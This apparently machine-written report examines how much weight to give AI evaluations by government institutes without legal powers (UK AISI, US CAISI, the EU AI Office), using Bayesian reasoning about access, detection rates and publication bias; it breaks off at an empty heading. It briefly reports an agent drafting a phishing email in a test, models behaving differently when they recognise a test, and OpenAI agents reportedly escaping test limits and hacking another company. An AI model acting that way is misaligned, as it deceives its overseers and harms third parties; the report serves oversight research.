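# How much weight to give AI evaluations by government research bodies without legal powers

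## What government AI institutes and AI regulators can and cannot do

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which testers give a model questions or tasks and compare what it does with a yardstick, such as a human expert's score or an older model's. AI companies evaluate their own models. Since the end of 2023, several governments have also run evaluations, through research institutes they founded for the purpose. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement. Neither has the power to make a company hand over a model or to stop it from releasing one.

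A regulator usually has statutory powers, meaning powers set in law to demand documents or access, order changes, or impose fines. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, draws a comparison with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. Government AI testers in the UK and the US run tests and publish some of the results, but they have no authority beyond that. They are non-statutory bodies, meaning that no act of a legislature created them or gave them powers. Whether that should lower anyone's confidence in a published result depends on which power is missing and what sort of test produced the result.

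### What the tests are

The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, listed several techniques in an early account of its methods. The cheapest is an automated question set, which is broad but shallow. AISI's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A newer set, DualChem, which Scale AI built with the US centre, has 600 questions on chemistry knowledge that could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale ran it on roughly 30 models, which generally got about half the questions right; the best reached about 67%.

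Other techniques need more labour. In red-teaming, experts probe a model's abilities and try to break its protections. An uplift study compares how far people get with a harmful task when they have a model's help and when they use existing tools, such as a search engine. In an agent evaluation, the model gets tools, such as a web browser, and works through a long task mostly on its own. In AISI's example from 2023, when agents were much less capable than they are now, the research group METR told an agent to steal a student volunteer's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the student accurately and drafted a phishing email, but got stuck setting up an account to send it from.

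A reader also needs to know whether a result comes from a capability test or a safeguard test. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as breaking into a simulated computer network. A safeguard test measures whether an attacker can defeat the protections around the model, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests. The same product can show alarming capabilities and have strong safeguards, so knowing that a government tested it is of little use without knowing the kind of test.

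Outsiders can do pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model's release, only if the developer agrees or a law compels it to allow them. Access that depends on the developer's agreement is called voluntary access, and the developer may refuse or withdraw it. After release, anyone can test the model through the public service, though usually with its safeguards on. Testing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, requires no permission. Developers report tests, mostly their own and sometimes an institute's, in a system card, a document published with the model.

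A positive finding is a report that testers found the dangerous capability, weakness or behaviour they were looking for. A null result is a report that they did not find it, which may mean only that they missed it. A test's detection rate is the chance that it finds something that is really there. This rate depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, time and computing power that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test, can also lower the rate because the model may behave differently than in ordinary use.

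The weight of a result as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the result if a claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. For example, a hypothetical test might detect a capability in 80% of the models that have it and wrongly report it in 4% of the models that lack it. A positive result is then 20 times as likely if a model has the capability as if it doesn't (80 divided by 4). A null result is about 5 times as likely if the model lacks the capability (96 divided by 20), so it is also evidence, but much weaker.

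### Why governments built institutes

Officials with no testers of their own have to take a developer's word for what an unreleased model can do. The UK government set out to change that at the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the EU signed a declaration about the risks of the most advanced AI. Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* reported that a day later nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed that government agencies would test their next models before and after release. Ten countries and the EU also joined the testing arrangement, but China did not.

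The arrangement was voluntary and had no basis in statute. The UK turned a four-month-old government taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The Biden administration created a US AI Safety Institute, and leading companies volunteered to share details of their models with it. Japan, South Korea and Canada opened their own institutes in 2024. The British, Japanese and Canadian institutes rely on cooperation and cannot force a developer to take part.

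### AISI at the end of 2026

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* describes the new emphasis as serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team on criminal misuse was to work with the Home Office. The institute now states its mission more broadly, as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

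For most of its existence, AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department in July 2026, and *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) states that AISI "will move to the Cabinet Office", the department at the centre of government that supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office announced a new vice-chair for the institute in September (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, Cabinet Office, 2026), and the minister for AI now writes from the Cabinet Office's address in Whitehall. On 30 November, the AISI web page with its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still had the old department in its footer, but the footer is most likely out of date. The move puts AISI nearer to the prime minister but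 gives it no new power over companies.

The UK's AI Security Institute is large for a body of its kind. It had two dozen researchers in early 2024. By 2026 it reported more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, nearly two years' worth of the existing budget. These resources can help the institute draw out a model's capabilities more thoroughly, but they don't affect whether a developer gives it access.

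### CAISI, under several names

The US institute has had a harder time. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. By late October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. This report calls it CAISI because most of the work discussed in later sections carries that name.

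The centre's task list stayed almost word for word the same after the latest change, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. Its tasks include making "voluntary agreements" with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and guards American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. A CAISI official presented the centre's focus areas to a NIST audience in March 2026, and the first was the adoption of AI throughout the US economy (NIST, 2026). AISI's mission statement has no equivalent of these promotional duties. Such duties don't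 make a test result wrong, but a reader may fairly keep them in mind when CAISI compares American models with foreign ones.

CAISI gets about $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. A new director lasted days in April 2026, a successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre prominence and money. The former officials described a change in reporting lines but no altered findings.

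The Associated Press also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking since August why its reports on particular models no longer appeared. The claim that CAISI stopped publishing is slightly too broad, because on 24 November NIST issued a CAISI draft for public comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft gives guidance on how to run a kind of test but reports no findings about any model.

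### What "not a regulator" means

AISI has been frank about its limits from the start. Its 2024 account of its methods said that it "is not a regulator but provides a secondary check". Its evaluations are not comprehensive, and "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It gives developers feedback with no warranty of accuracy and takes no responsibility for their decisions to release. Some of this is standard legal caution. AISI also has a scientific reason not to call any system safe, because a test covers only the risks that somebody thought to test for, and the institute described its field as having virtually no established standards.

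The disclaimers still describe AISI's legal position. In July 2025 a parliamentary question asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), answering for the government in *AI Security Institute*, said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and made no commitment about the institute. In September 2026 the chair of a Commons committee asked, in House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked another company. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the chair of a different committee that ministers were keeping the "full range" of interventions under consideration.

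People tend to use "non-statutory" for at least three separate things that AISI lacks: a legal basis, a power to compel, and a power to act.

A legal basis is a statute that establishes a body and defines its job. Without one, a minister can rename, move or close the body without asking the legislature. Both AISI and CAISI have gone through such changes, though neither has been closed. NIST has a statute, but CAISI had none of its own in June 2026, when a committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill to supply one. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a discussion about budgets and hiring. The bill included $20 million a year, while its sponsor wanted $100 million. Such a statute makes a body harder to abolish, but does not by itself require developers to give it access.

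South Korea has already given its AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The institute opened in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute. Article 12 of the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to operate such an institute and lists its work as research, evaluation methods, standards and international cooperation. Article 40 gives the compulsory powers to the minister, who can demand materials from a company suspected of breaking certain duties, send officials to investigate, and order the company to stop or correct the violation. A company that ignores such an order can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The institute therefore has a firmer legal basis than AISI, but it still depends on someone else's powers or the developer's goodwill to get access to an unreleased model.

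A body can likewise have the power to compel access or information without the power to act on what it finds. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can subpoena records and witnesses, but its safety recommendations are not binding, and the aviation regulator decides whether to follow them. No government AI institute has quite this combination of powers and limits.

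Other parts of the same government may also have the power to act on an institute's findings. CAISI works with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls and belongs to the same department. AISI reports to ministers who can propose laws. A finding from either institute can therefore have consequences, even though AISI cannot order a change itself.

The power to compel access matters most directly to readers of a published result, because it affects which models the testers see, how much of each model they see, and for how long. The power to act on results, such as by issuing fines, mainly affects what happens afterwards, so a body without it can still measure correctly.

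### The EU AI Office

The clearest contrast is the EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up within itself by a decision in January 2024. The EU AI Act gives powers to the Commission and has the Office exercise them. These powers cover providers that place general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, on the EU market. Providers of the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", have extra duties. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

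If the Office suspects that a provider has understated how much its model helps with cyberattacks, it may begin by talking with the provider, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. Under Article 91, the Commission can then request the technical documentation that the provider is already required to keep, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

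If the documentation is not enough, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, and it can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

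Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the provider comply with its obligations. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce the risk. It can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The provider may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make those binding.

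The EU AI Act words these powers as "requests", which sounds like what AISI does, but Article 101 backs the requests with fines. A provider that intentionally or negligently refuses information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine and cancel, lower or raise it.

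The duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them, including by fines, took effect only on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act in a package it called the digital omnibus. As proposed, the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and widened the Office's supervision of systems that a company builds on its own model, but did not change the August 2026 date for the enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

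The Office can compel an evaluation only on one of the grounds in Article 92, whereas AISI can test a model because its researchers judge it risky or interesting. The Act also does not require a licence before a general-purpose model goes on sale. An institute with voluntary access may therefore see a model weeks before release, when the regulator has no routine test of its own.

| Body | Legal basis of its own | Can compel access or information | Can act on a finding |
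|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | No | No | No; advises ministers and developers |
| CAISI (US) | No as of June 2026; sits within NIST, which has one | No | No; other agencies may |
| AI Safety Institute (South Korea) | Yes, since January 2026 | No; the science minister can, on suspicion of a violation | No; the minister can order corrections |
| National Transportation Safety Board (US, not an AI body) | Yes | Yes, by subpoena | No; recommends only |
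| EU AI Office | Powers come from the AI Act, through the Commission | Yes, since August 2026 | Yes, through the Commission: measures, withdrawal, fines |

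## How access and publication change what a test result tells you

An institute's lack of legal powers matters to a reader of its results only if it changes how likely the testers were to get a particular result, or how likely they were to publish it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much difference this makes. The rule is easiest to use with odds, so that a probability of 30% becomes odds of 30 to 70:

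odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A result that is 12 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false has a likelihood ratio of 12. It turns odds of 30 to 70 into 360 to 70, a probability of about 84%. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim. *Weight of Evidence*, by the statistician I. J. Good, surveys this measure and its logarithm. The logarithm is convenient because its values for independent results add up.

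The formula has no term for what the tester may do next, so if AISI and a regulator with the power to recall products ran the same test on the same model with the same access, their results would have the same likelihood ratio. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) argues that evaluations are "meaningless without the necessary enforcement powers" to block dangerous models. This has some force as a point about protecting the public, since a company can read a worrying result and release the model anyway. But it is wrong to call the evaluations meaningless, because ministers, buyers and other agencies can learn from a measurement that nobody has to act on.

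Some complaints in the same essay do concern measurement: testers often could only send prompts to a model and couldn't see its training data, and developers could change a product after the test. By 2026 the group was separating measurement from enforcement more clearly. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but objected that the institute still relied on voluntary cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action.

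### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that before any test there is a 30% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability, such as breaking into a company's network unaided. The test wrongly reports the capability in 5% of models that lack it. Testers detect the capability in 60% of models that have it when they have shallow access, and in 90% when they have deep access.

Out of 2,000 such models, 600 have the capability and 1,400 don't. With shallow access, testers find it in 360 of the 600 and miss it in 240. They also wrongly report it in 70 of the models that lack it. A positive finding is therefore correct in 360 cases out of 430, or 84%. Of the 1,570 models with null results, 240 (15%) have the capability.

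With deep access, testers find the capability in 540 models and miss it in 60, with the same 70 false alarms. A positive finding is then correct 89% of the time, and a null result leaves a 4% chance that the capability is there. Shallow access therefore made a positive finding only 5 percentage points less reliable, but it made a null result almost four times as likely to be wrong. This is because correct findings fell by a third, from 540 to 360, while misses quadrupled, from 60 to 240.

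Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, state the asymmetry more strictly, saying that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds. That is right if "establish" means "prove", but a null result is still evidence. In the example, a null result from even the shallow test halves the probability that the model has the capability, from 30% to 15%.

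The asymmetry applies to questions about whether a model can do something at all. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that it does not apply to questions about how often a model does something. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1 prompt in 100 or 1 in 200, and testers try 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public set. A run with no harmful answers is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is strong evidence for that rate. Even a run with one harmful answer favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five on average.

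Rarer harms are much harder to rule out. If the rate of harmful answers is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, finding none in 520 prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, which is close to no evidence. Finding exactly one favours the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5. A reader who sees "no harmful outputs" in a report therefore needs to know how many prompts the testers tried and how rare a harm would still matter.

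### When some results stay unpublished

*Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* defines publication bias as occurring when a study's chance of being published depends on its results. The definition covers every step between starting a study and its appearance in print. For an AI institute, these steps might include the developer's review, a security check and a decision that a write-up isn't worth the time. Bias can arise without bad faith, since an institute may hold back a positive finding because the details would help an attacker.

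Suppose the institute with the 60% detection rate publishes half of its positive findings and 90% of its null results. The 2,000 models then divide as follows.

| What the public sees | Models with the capability | Models without it | Share with the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive finding | 180 | 35 | 84% |
| Null result | 216 | 1,197 | 15% |
| Nothing, though testers examined the model | 204 | 168 | 55% |

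Only 13% of the published results are positive (215 out of 1,628), while the true share is 21.5% (430 out of 2,000). Counting published reports therefore underestimates how often testers find something.

The absence of a published result is also informative. If a reader knows that the institute tested a model and has heard nothing since, the chance that the model has the capability rises from 30% to 55%. People tend to miss this inference. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a game in which one player could disclose private information to another or withhold it. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many of the receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld.

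People can also read too much into silence. If there is only an even chance that the institute tested the model, silence raises the figure to just 34%. And if an institute stops publishing all results, good or bad, silence about a particular model leaves the figure at 30%. CAISI's recent lack of reports on particular models may be an example.

The first two rows of the table have the same percentages as before the filter, 84% and 15%, because the filter depends only on the result. It removes half of the correct positive findings and half of the false alarms, so the share of positive findings that are correct doesn't change. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, illustrates this with simulated drug trials. In 500 runs he picked one of ten drugs at random, and in another 500 he picked the drug with the best measured effect. A given measured effect implied practically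 the same true effect either way.

This reassuring conclusion can fail in three ways. First, what gets published may depend on more than the test result. A developer has its own tests and may know which of the institute's findings are right. If developers blocked three quarters of the correct positive findings and let every false alarm through, the public would see 90 correct findings and 70 false ones, so a published positive would be right only 56% of the time. The opposite effect is at least as plausible. A developer may show the testers that an alarming result came from a bug, and they then drop it, which makes the published findings more reliable.

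Selective publication also changes what a published result means when testers run many tests on one model. *Supplement to the paper Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) proves that this kind of selection leaves the meaning of a published result unchanged when each study measures a different quantity, but not when all the studies measure the same one. Suppose testers run three independent tests for the same capability, each with a 60% detection rate, and the developer chooses which one to publish. It will pick a null result if there is one. After that null is published, there is still a 25% chance that the model has the capability, compared with 15% after a null from a single test. If the reader knew that all three tests were null, the chance would be 3%.

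Senn found a milder version of the problem when the ten drugs belonged to one chemical family whose average effect was unknown. Results for the other drugs then help estimate the effect of the one selected. Models from the same developer and generation are probably similar in this way, so unpublished results on one model would be evidence about the others.

Finally, testers may choose which analyses of a single test to report. The blog Data Colada (2014) discusses an experiment that its author and two colleagues ran to show how easily researchers can get a false result. By peeking at the data, dropping a condition and choosing a convenient control variable, they got the false result that listening to a Beatles song made undergraduates 1.4 years younger. According to the blog, such selective reporting invalidates Bayesian calculations as much as conventional significance tests. The Bayesian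 calculation goes wrong because the reader puts the wrong false-positive rate into the formula. If testers try five independent ways of scoring a test, each with the rates above, and report any that comes out positive, the true false-positive rate is about 23% rather than 5%. A positive finding is then right about 65% of the time instead of 84%.

### Four routes from missing powers to weaker evidence

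A lack of legal powers could affect which models an institute tests, how deeply and for how long it tests them, what it may publish, and how plainly it writes.

Developers who can refuse tests may withhold the models that worry them most. Suppose 30% of models have a dangerous capability, and developers offer testers 40% of those models but 80% of the rest. Then 18% of the models tested have the capability, compared with 56% of those not tested. You could infer little about the untested models from good results on the tested ones. An institute's own choices can have the opposite effect. The AI Security Institute explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best available, which are more likely than average to have dangerous capabilities.

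A reader should check who chose the model, which version was tested, and which comparable models came out in the same period without a test. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the model that the developer will release, but it described how similar they need to be as an open question. If a report doesn't state whether the tested version is the released one, its findings may not apply to the released model, especially findings about safeguards, which developers can change late.

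Deeper access and more time make a test more likely to find a problem if there is one. For a good test, AISI says it needs both the release version of the model and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests. Without the helpful-only version, a tester may mistake a refusal for an inability. AISI also says it needs to be able to switch other safeguards on and off and to train the model further. It wants technical discussions with the developer's own testers as well, because they know which prompts and tools get the best performance from the model.

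*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. At the lowest, testers can send prompts and read answers, with minimal background information. At the middle level, they can see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and can train it on their own data. At the highest, they have full access to those workings and comprehensive information about how the developer built and tested the model. Deeper access makes leaks of trade secrets more damaging, so a developer may have a legitimate reason to limit it.

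A statement that testers had "sufficient access" doesn't help much. In their Google-supported paper *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) found no agreed meaning for the phrase. Their paper covers private evaluators rather than government regulators, but the phrase is just as ambiguous when an institute uses it. A list of what the testers could and couldn't do is more useful.

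The list should include the number of days testers had. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In AISI's early scheme, automated tests took a few days, and the institute had low confidence that they showed a model's best performance. Expert testing took up to several weeks. Testers used the slower methods only if the quick ones turned up something concerning or surprising, so if a quick test missed a capability, they might not run the slower test that would have found it.

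The most useful thing to find in a report is a measured detection rate. To measure it, testers run the same procedure on a model that they know has the capability, and count how often they find it. Kaur, who calls this a positive control, writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the rate. The measured rate will be too high if the model under test recognises the test and holds back while the control doesn't. The number of attempts can't replace a measured rate, because attempts are not always independent. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial.

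What an institute may publish depends on its agreements with developers, which are usually private. A reader can still check whether the institute lists every model it has tested, including those without a report. Without such a list, a missing report could mean either that the model wasn't tested or that the results weren't published. It also helps to know whether the developer reviewed the text, who could veto it, and whether the report marks its redactions. If the only account of a government test is in the developer's system card, the developer chose what to include, so the account is more likely to be selective than a full report from the institute.

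Finally, a tester's incentives can affect how it words its findings. A tester who needs a developer's goodwill to see the next model has a reason to write "limited" where "substantial" would be fairer. Suppose the institute with shallow access describes a fifth of its positive findings as if they were null results. A positive verdict is still right 84% of the time, but a reassuring verdict now leaves a 19% chance that the model has the capability, instead of 15%. Testers also have an incentive to exaggerate, since an institute that exists to study dangers may find it easier to get money when it finds some. Exaggeration would make positive findings less reliable.

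Numbers are the best protection against both. If a report states that a model finished an attack in 6 out of 10 attempts, and describes the attack and the conditions, readers can judge the result without relying on the report's adjectives. AISI has also described a form of preregistration, in which it approves the experiments and a draft report, including the kind of headline claims to expect, before it starts testing. This leaves less room for softening and for choosing among analyses, though some remains because the preregistration doesn't cover the final prompts and settings. AISI also keeps the tasks it uses for tuning separate from the tasks it uses for scoring, so testers can't tune a model to the questions they will score it on.

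### What if the numbers are wrong?

Nearly all the inputs above are guesses. No one knows whether 30% of new models have a given dangerous capability, and few reports give a detection rate. The conclusions would be useless to someone reading a real report if they held only for these numbers.

Suppose deeper access raises a test's detection rate, d, from 60% to 90% and leaves its false-positive rate, f, unchanged. The weight of a positive finding is d/f, so it rises by a factor of 1.5. The weight of a null result, as evidence that the capability is absent, is (1 − f)/(1 − d), so it rises by a factor of 4. These factors don't depend on the value of f or on how likely a reader thought the capability was before the test. Two readers who start with probabilities of 10% and 60% can therefore disagree about whether a model is dangerous and still agree that poor access weakens the null result more.

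| Assumptions | After a null result, 60% detection | After a null result, 90% detection | After a positive finding, 60% detection | After a positive finding, 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 30%, false positives 5% | 15% | 4% | 84% | 89% |
| Prior 10%, false positives 5% | 4% | 1% | 57% | 67% |
| Prior 60%, false positives 5% | 39% | 14% | 95% | 96% |
| Prior 30%, false positives 20% | 18% | 5% | 56% | 66% |

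In the table, the chance that a model has the capability after a positive finding ranges from 56% to 96%, depending on the assumptions. The argument can help a reader judge which results to trust more, but a reader who wants a probability has to justify a prior and a false-positive rate.

Better access strengthens null results more than positive findings only if the test's detection rates before and after the improvement add up to more than 100%. If access improves a very poor test's detection rate from 10% to 50%, the weight of a positive finding grows fivefold and the weight of a null result not quite twofold. For any test that works better than chance, a positive finding outweighs a null result as long as false alarms are rarer than misses. A test that catches 97% of cases misses only 3%, so if it raises false alarms 5% of the time, its null results are more informative than its positive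 findings.

The more serious doubt is whether access leaves the false-positive rate unchanged. Charnock and colleagues expect more access and time to reduce false positives as well as misses, because testers can rerun tests and put the results in context. Suppose that deep access raises detection from 60% to 90% and lowers false positives from 5% to 2%. Going back to shallow access then reduces the weight of a positive finding from 45 to 12 and the weight of a null result from 9.8 to 2.4, which are almost equal losses in proportion.

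How much more a positive finding tells you than a negative one depends on what the testers count as positive. If a model breaks into a test network, the testers can confirm it by inspecting the network, and deeper access to the model would add little. A judgement that a model gave a novice "meaningful help" with a biology task is much easier to get wrong, and a rushed tester with a small sample could err in either direction.

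## Who has been allowed to test which models

Nine companies promised at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let governments test their next models, but no one had the power to hold them to it. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned two officials less than a week after the summit, and *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) is the transcript. In the spring of 2024 the press reported that most of the companies were not giving the British institute early access, and MPs asked the government to name any developer that refused.

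The first results published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) fit those reports. Its *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, announced tests of cyber, chemical and biological, safeguard and autonomy risks, all on models that the public could already use. AISI may have had early access to other models that it couldn't write about, but outsiders couldn't tell. Access had improved by November 2024, when AISI and its US counterpart published a joint pre-deployment test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In August 2026, Sandle reported that the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, had told Reuters that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model, but within weeks that was no longer true.

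### What the agreements promise

Developers grant access under memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which set out in writing what each side intends to do. CAISI announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which date from 2024, continue under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). AISI has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The terms are mostly private, so outsiders have to infer them from accounts of the testing.

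Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises the most detailed accounts, which Anthropic and OpenAI published on 6 October 2025. Anthropic let both institutes attack successive versions of the filters that guard Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 against dangerous requests. OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and let it read the reasoning of the monitor that watches for unsafe content. The testers also had non-public tools and documents, and could see how the filters reacted in real time. This is much more access than sending prompts and reading answers, and it includes the helpful-only model that AISI considers essential. It was mostly for testing safeguards, though, and a developer might give less for a capability test.

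No developer has publicly promised testers a minimum number of days. Whittaker's summary mentions "sustained engagement", but AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that same autumn. A developer can give testers deep access but little time, so a reader needs to know about both.

Confidentiality is easier to see in practice than in the agreements. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes AISI's red team sending a system thousands of automated prompts until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. The newspaper agreed to withhold the system's name for safety reasons. Finding a danger in an unnamed model should make a reader slightly more worried about every model it could be, but it provides little evidence about any one of them.

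It isn't publicly known whether a developer can delay, edit or veto an institute's report. The accounts from October 2025 focus on flaws that led to fixes. CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day, and AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that led to changes in OpenAI's products and filters. Writing mainly about repaired flaws makes sense for security, but it means the published number of flaws is a minimum, and the developers' accounts probably make the safeguards look easier to repair than they are.

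The agreements also let the company decide whether to release a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* argues that outside testing is of limited use if the testers can't verify that a model is safe to release and the company doesn't have to listen to them. The article acknowledges that OpenAI's updated safeguards for GPT-5.5 may have been robust, which is fair, but outsiders would need to retest them to be sure.

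Parliament could press for the missing terms, but one of its committees has had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to the institute's director that his committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its request to meet. The committee wanted evidence on AI and the workforce, not on access to models.

### The American review

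In the summer of 2026 the US government began to decide who could use new American models, so a developer's consent was not always enough to get access. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline days after unveiling them. Officials worried about the Mythos models' ability to find software flaws. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

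OpenAI faced a similar restriction, but as a request instead of an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which chief executive Sam Altman told staff that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI nevertheless agreed to offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers that the administration approved. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models, while the White House called the process voluntary. But a company that has just watched a rival lose two products to a government order may not feel free to refuse a request.

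The reviews are formally based on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It lets developers give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release, and it expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. The order also called for a testing framework, which the White House finished in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) reports that they cover only models that developers keep under their own control, which excludes open-weight models.

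The framework is secret. On 4 August the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to show it to anyone but a select group of companies. CBS News found that the text was still unpublished on 10 September. The list of qualifying models is also hard to reconstruct, because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) chooses them through a classified process.

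This secrecy makes the American reviews nearly useless as public evidence. Readers often don't know whether the agencies tested a model, let alone which tests they ran or what result would have counted as bad.

The Next Web (2026) reports, for example, that the US government examined GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in early September, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said officials hadn't asked for any changes. The article rightly calls this "a weaker statement than it sounds". Officials might have found nothing, or found a dangerous capability and decided that OpenAI's safeguards were good enough. They also had no power under the order to insist on a change. AISI reported on 1 December 2026 that Astra could break into AISI's hardest simulated network with safeguards off, so the lack of requested changes didn't mean that the model had no dangerous capabilities.

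Some U.S. senators objected to the secrecy. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (August 2026), they asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy within 30 days. They also wanted Congress to help write a "public, durable, and technically grounded" framework in law, so that companies and their customers would know the rules.

### The interruption of autumn 2026

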